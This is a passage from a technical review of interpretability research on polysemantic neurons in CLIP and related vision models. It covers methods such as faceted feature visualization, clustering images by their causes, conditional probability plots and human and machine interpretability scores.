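The lists of texts also don't directly show whether the images that activate a neuron belong to one concept, because they describe what the neuron adds to the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which classes the work of Gandelsman and colleagues as an output-based explanation, treats explaining what activates a neuron and explaining its effect on the output as different problems that may need different methods. It presents an explanation that covers both as the ideal.

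In an MLP layer, a row of the first matrix determines what activates a neuron, and a column of the second determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. These weights are separate, so what a neuron adds need not match what activates it. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) suggests that what an MLP detects may be interpretable as image patterns, and what it adds may be interpretable in terms of classes. A neuron could respond only to yachts but push the output towards both "yacht" and "limousine", perhaps because their captions use similar words. Its description would then look polysemantic even though the neuron responded to one concept.

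The pictures make this less likely for neuron 2914, since it has its largest effects on some pictures of cars and some of boats. Their ranking depends partly on how later heads weight each position, so they aren't necessarily the pictures that activate the neuron most. But a neuron must be active on an image to have a large effect there, so cars and boats must both activate it.

Some broader evidence suggests that what these neurons detect matches what they add. Gandelsman and colleagues used the neurons to locate objects in images. For each class name, they took the 200 neurons whose directions matched it most strongly and averaged the maps of where those neurons were active. They then labelled the more active regions as the object. This classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested.

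Neurons that affect the score for "dog" must tend to be active on dogs. But averaging 200 neurons hides whatever else each one responds to, which presumably differs from neuron to neuron. We would therefore expect this result whether each neuron responded to one concept or several.

### Misleading CLIP with shared concepts

If the neurons that help CLIP recognise deer also respond to something else, then adding that thing to a picture of a dog should make CLIP more likely to answer "deer". Gandelsman and colleagues tested this with generated images for five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten everyday categories.

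For each pair, they found the 100 neurons that contributed most to telling the two classes apart, and collected prominent words from those neurons' descriptions. They then generated pictures that combined the correct object with things those words named, and removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong object or lacked the correct one. For comparison, they repeated the process with 100 random neurons, and with words chosen without using neurons, whose text vectors best matched the difference between the two classes.

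The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that misled CLIP, over three runs:

| Correct object and wrong answer | Words from the most relevant neurons | Words chosen without neurons | Words from random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, mistaken for deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird, mistaken for frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship, mistaken for automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship, mistaken for truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
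| Horse, mistaken for automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The result for dogs and deer is striking and varied little between runs. The results for the other pairs are much weaker. For birds and frogs, the figure was 8.0 with the relevant neurons (standard deviation 4.5) and 5.0 without neurons (standard deviation 2.9), so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the relevant neurons gave the highest figure for every pair. Their descriptions evidently contain information about what misleads CLIP that is harder to find by comparing words alone.

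This comes closer to the causal test in the definition of polysemanticity that Barez and colleagues use than a list of words does, because it shows an effect on CLIP's answers. But each picture contained several cues drawn from the descriptions of many neurons, so a success doesn't show that any particular neuron has two meanings.

The cues may also have been related to the wrong class. Gandelsman and colleagues filtered out synonyms of that class, but this would not necessarily remove things that people associate with it. If the cues for "deer" included woodland, for example, a picture of a dog in a wood could mislead CLIP even if every neuron involved stood for one coherent topic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CLIP's neurons link different things in ways that cause errors, but weaker evidence that those things are unrelated.

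### Splitting neurons by attention head

If a neuron mixes several concepts, perhaps each route from the neuron to the output carries only one of them. Bu and Gandelsman investigated this in CLIP's ResNets, where the last convolutional layer feeds a single attention step. In RN50x16, this step has 48 heads working in parallel. A neuron-head pair is the route from one neuron through one head to the output, and its contribution is

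r(I) = Σ aᵢ(I) · zᵢ(I) · v

The sum runs over positions in the image. The neuron's activation at position i is zᵢ(I), the head's weight for that position is aᵢ(I), and v is a fixed vector that depends on the neuron and the head.

Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction is enough to represent each pair, because using only one left accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. This follows from the formula, since the activations and weights add up to a single number that multiplies v, so we can't infer from the result whether a pair has a single meaning.

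To judge polysemanticity, Bu and Gandelsman took the ten images, out of a set of 1,000, on which each neuron or pair made its largest contributions. They represented each image as a vector of length 1 and calculated the inertia of the ten vectors, usually defined as the sum of their squared distances from their average. Low inertia means that the images are alike, which they treat as a sign of less polysemanticity. By raw count, far more pairs than neurons had low inertia.

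A raw count is misleading here because there are many more pairs than neurons. RN50x16 has 3,072 neurons in this layer and 48 heads, which makes about 147,000 neuron-head pairs. If the same proportion of pairs and neurons had low inertia, there would be 48 times as many low-inertia pairs as low-inertia neurons. Bu and Gandelsman plot the distributions but don't state the proportions, which would be the fairer comparison.

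Inertia also can't separate the two possibilities that matter most, which are that a neuron has two distinct concepts or one broad topic. If a neuron's top ten images form two groups of five, with identical vectors within each group and a right angle between the groups, the neuron looks as if it has two distinct concepts, and the inertia is 5. If the images form no groups and any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.44, the neuron might have one broad topic, but the inertia is still 5.

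A better measure would look for separate groups among the images that activate a neuron. Gupta and Kumar propose one in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025). They test it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using CLIP's two encoders to compare images and match them with texts. They sort the 50 image patches that most activate a unit into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores, each adjusted for chance: how well separated the clusters are, how closely they follow the dataset's class labels, and how much better the best-matching text fits each cluster than the next-best text does.

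However, the adjustment for chance has a flaw. To estimate how much separation would occur by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patch vectors together. Rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged, so the rotated patches have the same clusters as the originals. The naming score also doesn't require different clusters to have different names.

Reported scores on the index are higher in later layers, but it also gives higher scores when clusters are easy to name. Part of the increase may therefore come from later units having clearer subjects, rather than mixing more of them. Looking for separate, nameable groups still seems right, but nobody appears to have applied a corrected version of the index to CLIP's own neurons.

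Splitting a neuron by head sometimes gives a clearer description. The top images for neuron 2384 in RN50x16 show routers, but its text description begins with "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". When Bu and Gandelsman considered only the neuron's route through head 35, "routers" came first. Anyone who judged the whole neuron by its words would probably call it polysemantic or uninterpretable, even though most of its images share an obvious subject, so a strange list of words isn't enough to infer that a neuron has several meanings. The descriptions of these ResNet neurons may also be less reliable, because a single direction approximates them less well than it does the neurons in CLIP's vision transformers.

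The descriptions can also miss a real distinction. The pair that contributes most on images of butterfly clothing has "butterfly" at the top of its list but no word for clothing. Bu and Gandelsman therefore searched for such narrower concepts by examining images, with help from ChatGPT, and found several in each of six neurons. They had drawn the six at random from thirty neurons whose directions closely matched an English word, so neurons with an obvious subject were probably overrepresented.

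Bu and Gandelsman illustrate that the pairs remain polysemantic with the sixth of the top ten images for the butterfly pair and the ninth for the router pair. One stray image in ten is weak evidence of a second concept, but there is good reason to expect that splitting by head won't fully separate a neuron's meanings. A neuron's activation is a single number, so if the neuron responds to both bicycles and wedding cakes, the activation doesn't indicate which was present. A head can separate the two only by giving different weights to the positions where they appear.

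## Telling several facets of one concept from several concepts

A neuron that fires for a politician's face, a campaign logo and the politician's written name may represent one concept or three. We can't tell which by counting its facets, because polysemantic neurons have several facets too.

Researchers have looked for evidence more objective than their own judgment of which things are related. Some synthesise an image of each facet and check whether the facets share a visual feature. Others trace which units in the layer below activated the neuron for each image, and group the images by those units. Both approaches are better at separating facets than at showing whether they belong to one concept.

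### Drawing a neuron's preferred image

Feature visualization usually starts from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats this many times. The resulting image should therefore lack the incidental background details of a photograph.

A single picture can't easily represent a neuron with several facets. Goh and colleagues report that optimising an image to activate such a neuron often produces either a nonsensical mix of two facets or only one of them. They suspect the outcome depends on mutual inhibition, in which evidence for one facet suppresses the response to another. For example, suppose a cat's head and a car each raise a neuron's activation by 5. Without inhibition, an image containing both raises it by 10, so the optimisation mixes them. If inhibition reduces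 that total to 3, an image of only one activates the neuron more, and the starting noise may determine which one appears.

A blend of spider legs, mask and lettering could come from a neuron that responds to one subject or to three, and a picture of a single facet makes any neuron look monosemantic. Earlier researchers had tried starting the optimisation from varied images that activate the neuron, or adding a term that rewards variety in the activations of earlier layers. Goh and colleagues wanted to choose which facet to visualise.

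### Steering the picture towards a theme

Their method, faceted feature visualization, begins with a collection of images on a theme, such as faces, logos or text. They train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations in a lower layer, to distinguish these images from generic natural ones. They then search for the image x that maximises

f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g converts the image into the lower layer's activations, and f converts those into the neuron's activation. The first term, f(g(x)), is therefore what ordinary feature visualization maximises. The vector w holds the probe's weights, which are high for lower units whose activity indicates the theme. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how fast the neuron's activation changes as each lower unit's activation changes. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the dot multiplies each entry of the result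 by its probe weight and sums the products.

Each entry of g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) is a lower-layer unit's activation times the neuron's sensitivity to it, which roughly estimates how much that unit contributes to the neuron's activation. The second term therefore rewards images in which units associated with the theme activate the neuron.

A simpler second term, w · g(x), would increase with any sign of the theme. Goh and colleagues found that it produced much worse pictures, and they believe the gradient helps by filtering out lower units that are irrelevant to the neuron. Suppose the probe for text gives a weight of 1 to two lower units, one for the letters in "spider" and one for the letters in "bank", and both have an activation of 2. The Spider-Man neuron's gradient is 0.5 for the "spider" unit and 0 for the "bank" unit. Under the simpler term, each unit adds 2, so drawing "bank" raises the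 score as much as drawing "spider". With the gradient included, the "spider" unit adds 1 and the "bank" unit adds nothing. The picture should then fill with writing that activates this neuron rather than writing in general.

For CLIP, the researchers took images of architecture, interiors and nature from a dataset of scenes, poses from an object-detection dataset, and faces from two collections of portraits. Steering emotion neurons towards faces produced smiles, crying and wide-eyed shock. Steering the surprise neuron towards text produced words of shock and surprise, similar to the slang that activates it in real images.

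A face and a word that come from separate optimisations and express the same emotion are better evidence that a neuron has one subject than a blended picture would be. The pictures can also contain things that the researchers didn't know to look for. An early visualization of a South Africa neuron included the word "Imbewu", which the researchers later learned was the title of a South African television drama, so wishful labelling can't easily explain the match.

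### The cat-and-car unit

Feature visualization can help show whether a unit responds to several concepts or to one feature they share. Unit 4e:55 in Inception v1 responds to both cats and cars. If it detected only a shape common to eyes and headlights, a pair of bright round shapes should be enough to activate it, and whiskers would not raise its activation. Its visualization contains whiskers, which counts against that explanation.

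This is a good argument against a shared shape. But hardly anyone would propose a shared shape for the Spider-Man neuron, because a tarantula looks nothing like a printed word. The same reasoning would lead us to conclude that this neuron detects spiders, costumes and lettering independently, and so must be polysemantic too. We resist that conclusion because we know, from outside the pictures, that spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider" have a subject in common, whereas cats and cars don't.

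A neuron's facets may share a shape, share only a subject, or share neither. Feature visualization can rule out a shared shape, but it can't distinguish a shared subject from a coincidence. It could still help with conjoined neurons. If steering the visualization of the Philadelphia neuron towards architecture produced the city's skyline, for instance, the neuron could not merely detect the letters "Phil". But for looser associations, such as the Hitler neuron's response to German food, a clear picture of a sausage would not settle whether the facets belong to one concept.

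The experimenter also has to choose the themes. The neuron for waste containers also responds to necklaces, but none of the themes that Goh and colleagues list covers jewellery, so steering towards those themes could easily miss the necklaces. Steering could also exaggerate a response. Because the second term pulls the image towards the theme, a neuron that responds only faintly to faces might still yield a vivid face.

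Goh and colleagues chose the visualization that best illustrated each neuron. That is reasonable in a survey meant to illustrate the neurons, but it means we can't judge from the published pictures how common clean facets are. Goh and colleagues also had difficulty getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, and did not find out why.

A more basic worry is that a synthetic image, which looks unlike any photograph, may activate the neuron through different lower-layer units than photographs do. Checking this would require looking at those units.

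### Sorting images by their causes

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, do look at the lower units, and they use real images. They assume that each feature of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, a set of connected units that detects it. For every image and every unit i in the layer below, they calculate

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂A/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the lower unit's activation and A is the neuron's. This is the same product of activation and sensitivity that steers a faceted visualization. Each image gives a vector of these contributions, with one entry per lower unit.

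The method takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and divides their contribution vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron. A new image is assigned to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its contribution vector.

Images could instead be clustered by the activations of the whole layer, but these reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron in the experiments detects vegetation on the horizon. An aeroplane or a boat in the scene has little to do with why this neuron fired, and it has little effect on the contributions, but it changes the layer's activations a good deal.

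Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. They used CLIP only to judge the results, and didn't test the method on CLIP's own neurons. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron, and measured whether CLIP gave similar vectors to crops in the same cluster and different vectors to crops in different clusters. By this measure, clustering by contributions worked better than clustering by activations, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that future work should use human feedback.

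The images for one neuron split into lipstick and boars, which look like two concepts. Another neuron's images split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. The single description "white spots" seems to fit that neuron well, and the clusters differ only in what the spots are on. The number of clusters doesn't show how many concepts a neuron detects either, because the researchers chose it, using two in the main experiments and up to five in others. With two centres, k-means will normally divide any neuron's images in two, even if the neuron detects only one thing.

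Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (*DUNE*, 2026) do not fix the number of clusters in advance. They work with units that take a weighted sum of the layer below, so each lower unit's contribution is exactly its activation times its weight. They scale every contribution vector to length 1, so that the clusters depend on the pattern of contributions and not their overall strength. Then they apply HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points, infers how many there are, and leaves ambiguous points out.

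They then build a subunit for each cluster by dividing up the original unit's incoming weights. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans. If a lower unit contributes mainly on pictures of oceans, the ocean subunit gets its whole weight, but if it doesn't contribute mainly on any one of the three, each subunit gets a third. The divided weights add up to the original ones, so the subunits' activations add up to the original activation and the network's output stays the same.

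The table shows two of their measures, as percentages. The similarity score compares the 100 images that most activate a unit, using the encoder's own representations. The prediction score is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from a single concept.

| Encoder and units | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original units | 36.2 | 10.5 |
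| DINOv2, split at random | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DINOv2, split by causes | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| SigLIP 2, original units | 35.0 | 12.4 |
| SigLIP 2, split by causes | 68.0 | 24.0 |

The random-split control shows that having more and smaller units achieves very little by itself, so the pattern of causes must contain information about what is in the images.

The test on SigLIP 2 is the closest of these to the question here, because SigLIP 2 is an image-and-text model similar to CLIP, but it may reveal little about CLIP's neurons. In DINOv2, the units that Bağcı and colleagues split are the 768 numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, not the 3,072 hidden units that produce them, and the same is probably true of SigLIP 2. Like residual-stream coordinates, these numbers are not neurons in the stricter sense. The images also came from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects, so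 the test had little chance of revealing a unit that responds to both a thing and its written name.

### How many pieces?

In one configuration, Bağcı and colleagues found more than one cluster in 673 of the 768 DINOv2 units (88%). The number of clusters depends on how many activations they include and how small a cluster may be, so this result doesn't establish that 88% of the units are polysemantic. They adjusted both settings so that the total number of subunits would match the sparse autoencoders they were comparing against.

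For the same DINOv2 layer, they report versions with about 4, 8 and 16 subunits per original unit. The similarity score rose from 62.7 to 64.9 to 66.8, and the prediction score rose too, even though the layer had not acquired new concepts. A finer division groups images that are more alike, so the similarity score doesn't show when the method has finished separating concepts and begun separating facets of one concept.

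Their comparison by AI judges has the same weakness. Three vision-language models compared pairs of grids, each showing the nine images that most activate a unit, and picked the more coherent one. On DINOv2, the subunits won 67% of their comparisons with units from other methods, while the original units won 43%. But nine photographs of spiders would surely look more coherent than a mixture of spiders, costumes and printed words. The judges would therefore probably prefer the Spider-Man neuron's separate facets to the whole neuron, even if the neuron had only one concept.

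Splitting a unit by its causes can still be useful. Bağcı and colleagues tried to make LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, omit one object from its captions. Setting the relevant subunits to zero removed the object in 69% of cases and preserved 56% of the other objects. Setting the original units to zero removed it in only 19% of cases but preserved 78% of the others. The subunits evidently have more specific effects, but facets of a single concept could too. If researchers could isolate the part of a CLIP neuron that responds to writing, they might be able to weaken typographic attacks without stopping the neuron from recognising the object itself.

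### Sorting images by appearance

The polysemanticity index of Gupta and Kumar ignores causes and clusters image patches by appearance. It multiplies the scores for separation (S), class labels (Q) and text descriptions (D):

PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

Each factor is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the raw score exceeds its average under chance. A score at chance level gives a factor of 0.5. The index is the product of the three factors, so one poor score is enough to lower it. A unit with no structure should have an index of about 0.125, and the maximum is 1.

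The text score is meant to keep facets of one concept from being counted as separate concepts. In the ImageNet ResNet-50 that Gupta and Kumar tested, channel 1721 fires for dogs' faces, and its patches form minor clusters by pose. These clusters get a low text score because their descriptions are similar, which lowers the index even though their separation alone might suggest two or more concepts. Channel 1680 has a high index, and its patches divide roughly evenly into column-like structures and foliage. Most high-scoring units in the last block of layers had two or three clusters.

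The idea is sensible, but the text score depends heavily on which encoder processes the descriptions. When Gupta and Kumar used a different encoder, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only about 0.21. Rankings of units by the full index also changed a good deal with the number of patches, with a correlation of about 0.42 between the rankings from 40 and 50 patches.

Some of Gupta and Kumar's reported results are hard to reconcile. They test how well the index distinguishes real units from randomised data, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the same block of layers, they report 0.987 in their table and 0.599 in their text. The separation score alone scores 1.000, although they describe randomising the data for it by rotation, which leaves the clusters unchanged.

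Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring units by replacing the patch that activated the unit most in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range, while a patch from the unit's other cluster lowered it significantly. They take this as evidence that the clusters are causally relevant.

The drop is odd, though, if the unit is like the cat-and-car unit, because patches from both clusters activate the unit strongly and swapping one for the other should keep the activation high. Perhaps the surroundings matter, and foliage activates the unit less in the middle of a building. Or perhaps the pasted patch looked unnatural. In either case, the experiment doesn't show that the unit responds to two things independently.

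The index would have another problem with CLIP's own neurons, because it relies on CLIP's vectors, which reflect the associations under investigation. CLIP places an image of the word "Francis" close to one of the word "France", so a neuron that responds to both might well be scored as having one concept.

### Whether separate causes mean separate concepts

Bağcı and colleagues assume that if two distinct concepts activate the same unit, the network should have used different circuits to detect them. Even if this is always true, different circuits don't necessarily indicate different concepts. A photograph of a spider has legs and hairs, while the printed word "spider" has letters, so the network has to start processing them differently. Sorting images by the circuits that activate the neuron would probably separate the Spider-Man neuron's photographs from its words, just as it would separate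 cats from cars in a neuron that responds to both. The clusters wouldn't show which images represent different concepts and which represent facets of the same one.

The assumption does support the opposite inference: if all the images that activate a unit have the same causes, they probably belong to one concept. For example, HDBSCAN found only one cluster for unit 37 in DINOv2, which is some evidence that the unit is monosemantic. It isn't conclusive, because a unit in the layer below might itself respond to both cats and cars. Images of both would then activate unit 37 through the same lower unit and appear to have one cause.

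Dreyer and colleagues and Bağcı and colleagues examine only the layer immediately below the unit. For a neuron late in CLIP, that layer may already contain units that respond to both the photograph and the word. If so, the two facets would share their immediate causes, and the method would keep them together. Tracing the causes back through several layers could show where the routes join. If many earlier units already responded to both photographs of spiders and the word "spider", CLIP would seem to treat them as one thing throughout, whereas cats and cars might share only a single unit. Nobody appears to have published such a trace for CLIP's multimodal neurons, and it might not be decisive, since the facets of any concept have to first meet somewhere.

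A more promising test is whether some of a neuron's facets predict the others. Goh and colleagues use a version of this test for neurons that respond weakly to part of a world map, since such a response could easily be spurious. They recommend checking whether the neuron fires for the same region on several maps and whether it responds to the names of countries or cities there. Someone who knew only which place names activate a region neuron could guess roughly where on the map it would respond, but unit 4e:55's response to cats gives no reason to expect that it also responds to cars.

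Researchers could test this by showing judges only the words that activate a neuron and asking which of ten photographs activates it most. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. Judges should do much better than that on neurons with one subject, including the broad topics that Goh and colleagues describe. They should do less well on neurons with unrelated subjects when the photograph comes from a subject that the words don't cover. The judges would also have to explain their choices, because a pun can lead to a correct guess. For example, a judge who noticed the "angel" in "Los Angeles" might correctly predict that the angel neuron responds to California.

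## Strongest images and the rest of a neuron's activity

Most of the evidence so far comes from the images that activate a neuron most. Goh and colleagues relied heavily on such images for their count of 50 neurons, and the methods that cluster images by cause or by appearance start from a unit's top 50 or 100. But a neuron also responds more weakly to many other images, and the top images can't show whether those belong to the same concept.

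### Labelling images at every level of activation

Goh and colleagues examined the full range of activity of three neurons, which they associate with Donald Trump, East Africa and mental illness. For each neuron, they drew a conditional probability plot, which shows the share of images in each of several categories at a given level of activation.

The researchers divided the range from the neuron's strongest inhibition to its strongest activation into bins of equal width. They then ran images from the same source as CLIP's training data through the encoder and took a fixed number for each bin. Filling the most extreme bins meant checking millions of images. Finally, a person who could not see the activations sorted the images into categories.

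Hiding the activations is a useful precaution, because someone who knew that a blurry picture of a rally had strongly activated the Trump neuron might be more inclined to label it as Trump. But the labeller knew the hypothesis about the neuron and chose the categories with it in mind. One researcher, Nick Cammarata, made all three plots and labelled more than 1,500 images, so the plots largely reflect one person's sense of which images belong together.

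The conditional probability plots also show only precision, the share of images at a given activation that belong to the concept. Goh and colleagues warn that the plots can hide very poor recall, the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron.

To see why, suppose that 10,000 of ten million images show Trump, and that the neuron misses 9,000 of them, leaving their activations near zero. Most images have activations near zero, so suppose that bin contains five million. Fewer than one in 500 of those would show Trump, and a sample of 50 would probably contain none. The plot would look perfect even though the neuron had missed 90% of the Trump images. Those misses would weaken the claim that the neuron stands for Trump, but they wouldn't make it polysemantic, because the missed images don't activate it.

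### The Trump neuron

The plot for this neuron uses about 650 images. Activation is measured in standard deviations from zero, and over 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Neuron activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve, where values that high would essentially never occur. "Related to" is broad here, because the neuron responds to caricatures, effigies and campaign hats as well as photographs.

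Goh and colleagues then searched the web for photographs of eleven people giving a speech at a microphone, discarded those that didn't show the face clearly, and compared the neuron's typical activation for each person. Photographs of Trump activated it most. It responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Because the search phrase was the same for everyone, a suit and a microphone can't easily explain why some politicians activate the neuron more than others. The comparison also gives some indication of recall, but only for clear photographs of speeches. The pattern fits the view that the neuron represents a topic centred on Trump.

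The neuron's strongest negative values came from images of civil rights activists, rainbow flags, the video game *Fortnite*, and musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem. The labelled sample contained only four images related to black and gay rights, so the researchers collected ten more for each subject. The new images reliably produced values between about −3 and −6 standard deviations.

But the ReLU removes negative values, so the rest of the network can't use this neuron to distinguish a photograph of Martin Luther King from any other image that fails to activate it. The negative values may help explain how the encoder computes the neuron, but they don't add a second meaning to the images that activate it.

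### Neurons with different content at medium strength

For the East Africa neuron, the labeller sorted more than 400 images. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national associations, including maps, television networks and the endings of web addresses. Medium activations were much more common, and their images seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Goh and colleagues say this was the first neuron they had studied closely whose content changed distinctly between medium and strong activations.

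Someone who saw only the top images would probably describe this neuron as a detector of national symbols, but that description would be wrong for most of the images that activate it. The neuron's name is also uncertain, because the country name that activates it most is "Ghana", a West African country.

Whether this neuron represents two concepts depends on what its medium activations represent. Goh and colleagues suggest that a person's apparent ethnicity is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. On this account, the neuron responds only to the likelihood that an image concerns a particular region, and medium activations indicate a lower likelihood.

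As an invented example, suppose 1% of images concern the region, so the odds are 1 to 99. If one of the region's flags is 500 times as common in those images as in others, seeing it raises the odds to about 5 to 1, or 83%. If people of African descent are five times as common in those images, seeing such a person raises the odds to only about 1 to 20, or 5%. A neuron that perfectly tracked the evidence for this one subject would therefore respond moderately to many pictures of people with no connection to the region, and most of its medium activations would come from images unrelated to it.

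The explanation is plausible, but almost any secondary response can count as weak evidence for the primary subject if the two ever appear together. Here the link is clear enough that the neuron isn't polysemantic in the way a neuron for bicycles and wedding cakes would be. But anyone who used it to find pictures of the region would mainly retrieve pictures of Black people, wherever they lived.

The mental illness neuron changes more gradually. Its strongest activations all belong to categories of negative mental states, and it responds to words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho". In its low and middle range it represents common negative emotions such as sadness, and it also responds weakly to images of drugs. There is no obvious boundary between the concepts of a clinical condition and ordinary unhappiness.

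These three neurons can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers chose them for their subjects and only one had a distinct change.

### How much the strongest images leave out

The plots overrepresent strong activations because every bin has the same width and contributes the same number of images. Finding the share of all activating images that belong to a concept requires weighting each activation level by how often it occurs.

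Take an invented neuron for which 95% of the top 1% of activating images show its concept, but only 30% of the rest do. The overall share is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.3065

or about 31%. A researcher who looked at the top 100 images would see about 95 that fit and would reasonably call the neuron monosemantic, although more than two-thirds of the images that activate it show something else.

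Strong activations may deserve more weight than weak ones. Goh and colleagues note that activations tend to follow an exponential distribution in their tails. If the whole distribution of positive activations were exponential, the top 1% of images would account for about 5.6% of the total activation, and weighting images by activation would raise the on-concept share only from 31% to 34%. For the share to reach half, the top 1% would have to carry about three-tenths of the total weight, which would require a much more concentrated distribution.

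The 30% is the important assumption. For a neuron like the Trump one, many of the remaining images might show his associates, and the result would depend on whether those images count as part of the concept. Still, the example shows that a very clean set of top images puts almost no limit on what the other 99% contain.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

In the two-image test by Zimmermann and colleagues, workers used the images that activate a unit most and least to judge which of two new images activates it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of them passed the attention checks.

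In the easiest version, the two CLIP models scored about 80%, like the other seven. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than the other eight models, but most of the differences between models in the paper were not statistically significant. They chose the number of units to detect a difference of about ten percentage points, the smallest they would consider practically relevant. They could easily have missed a smaller difference between CLIP and the other models, in either direction.

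The result is also weak evidence about multimodal neurons in particular. For each model, the researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it. A ResNet-50 has around 50 convolutional layers, and they also sampled from other layers, so on average fewer than two of the 84 units would have come from the last convolutional layer. A unit's strongest images also depend on the dataset, and these came from ImageNet, which has few politicians or written names. If the Trump neuron had been in the sample, its top images might have been ordinary photographs of men in suits, and workers would have had to guess at a subject that none of the images showed.

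Some workers saw feature visualizations instead of natural exemplars. Exemplars were more helpful than visualizations in all seven models that had them, including the CLIP ResNet-50. The researchers made no visualizations for the two vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound. The comparison somewhat favours exemplars, since both the exemplars and the test images were photographs from ImageNet, and visualizations don't look like either. Still, a visualization that captured what activates a unit should help people recognise it in photographs.

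### When the test images are less extreme

In the easiest version, the reference and test images for a unit's strong side all came from roughly its top 200 images. That is less than 0.02% of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training images.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, using less extreme test images but the same kind of reference images. The strong test image came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations in the medium version, and from the 95th and 85th percentiles in the harder versions. An image at the 99th percentile ranks around 12,800th out of 1.28 million, which most people would still call strong. Even so, accuracy fell sharply with exemplars and almost to the level of guessing with feature visualizations.

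Units that people understood well in the easy version of the task were not necessarily easy to understand in harder versions. A neuron that seems monosemantic from its top images therefore may not fit the same description at every level of activation.

However, the fall could have several causes. The medium images might show a second concept, which would make the unit polysemantic. They might show the same concept less clearly, such as a small bird in the corner of a garden. Or the workers might have misread the exemplars, for example by looking for birds when the unit responds to feathers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it records only whether people chose the right image. Labelling the images at each level could distinguish them.

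Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair because a unit's activations for its strongest images might form a separate peak with a different cause. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, found one peak and a smooth tail in each, and concluded that the less extreme images should reflect similar behaviour to the strongest ones.

A neuron's activations can have a smooth distribution with a single peak even if the neuron responds to different subjects at different strengths. For example, a unit might respond to dogs and boats, with boat pictures ten times as common. If its activations on each subject follow an exponential distribution, with an average of 5 for dogs and 1 for boats, the combined distribution falls smoothly from a single peak at zero. Yet about 98% of the images at an activation of 10 show dogs, compared with only about 9% at an activation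 of 2. The East Africa neuron may well have a smooth distribution too, even though the content of its images changes with activation.

### Replacing the people with a similarity score

The human experiment cost around $12,000 and covered a small sample of units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the workers with a calculation based on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers adjusted to match human judgements.

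For a test image q, let D(q) be its average similarity to the nine strongly activating reference images minus its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. Write q₊ for the test image that activates the unit strongly and q₋ for the one that activates it weakly. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ( c · [ D(q₊) − D(q₋) ] )

where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant c controls how confident the choice is. Suppose the strong test image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so D(q₊) is 0.3. If the weak test image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, D(q₋) is −0.05. The difference is 0.35, which is positive, so the calculation favours the correct answer. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 such trials.

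This score had a correlation with human accuracy of 0.98 across the models in the earlier experiment and 0.80 across individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that random variation in the human answers would have limited any method to about 0.82 across units. They also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two models. The 236 new workers who took the test did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

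The score therefore predicts human performance on this task very well. The researchers used it to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. Each model's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower averages. The researchers describe all the models as at least fine-tuned on ImageNet, so scores for the CLIP encoders among them might not apply to CLIP as OpenAI released it.

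Wider layers tended to have higher scores, as we would expect if superposition makes units harder to understand and is less necessary in wide layers. But that trend comes from averages over just five groups of layers, and the researchers caution that width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

The score may not measure whether a unit represents an idea. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because its units depended strongly on colour, and it is hard to see how such units could represent ideas. During training, the score peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a unit that responds to an abstract subject could score lower than one that detects the colour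 blue.

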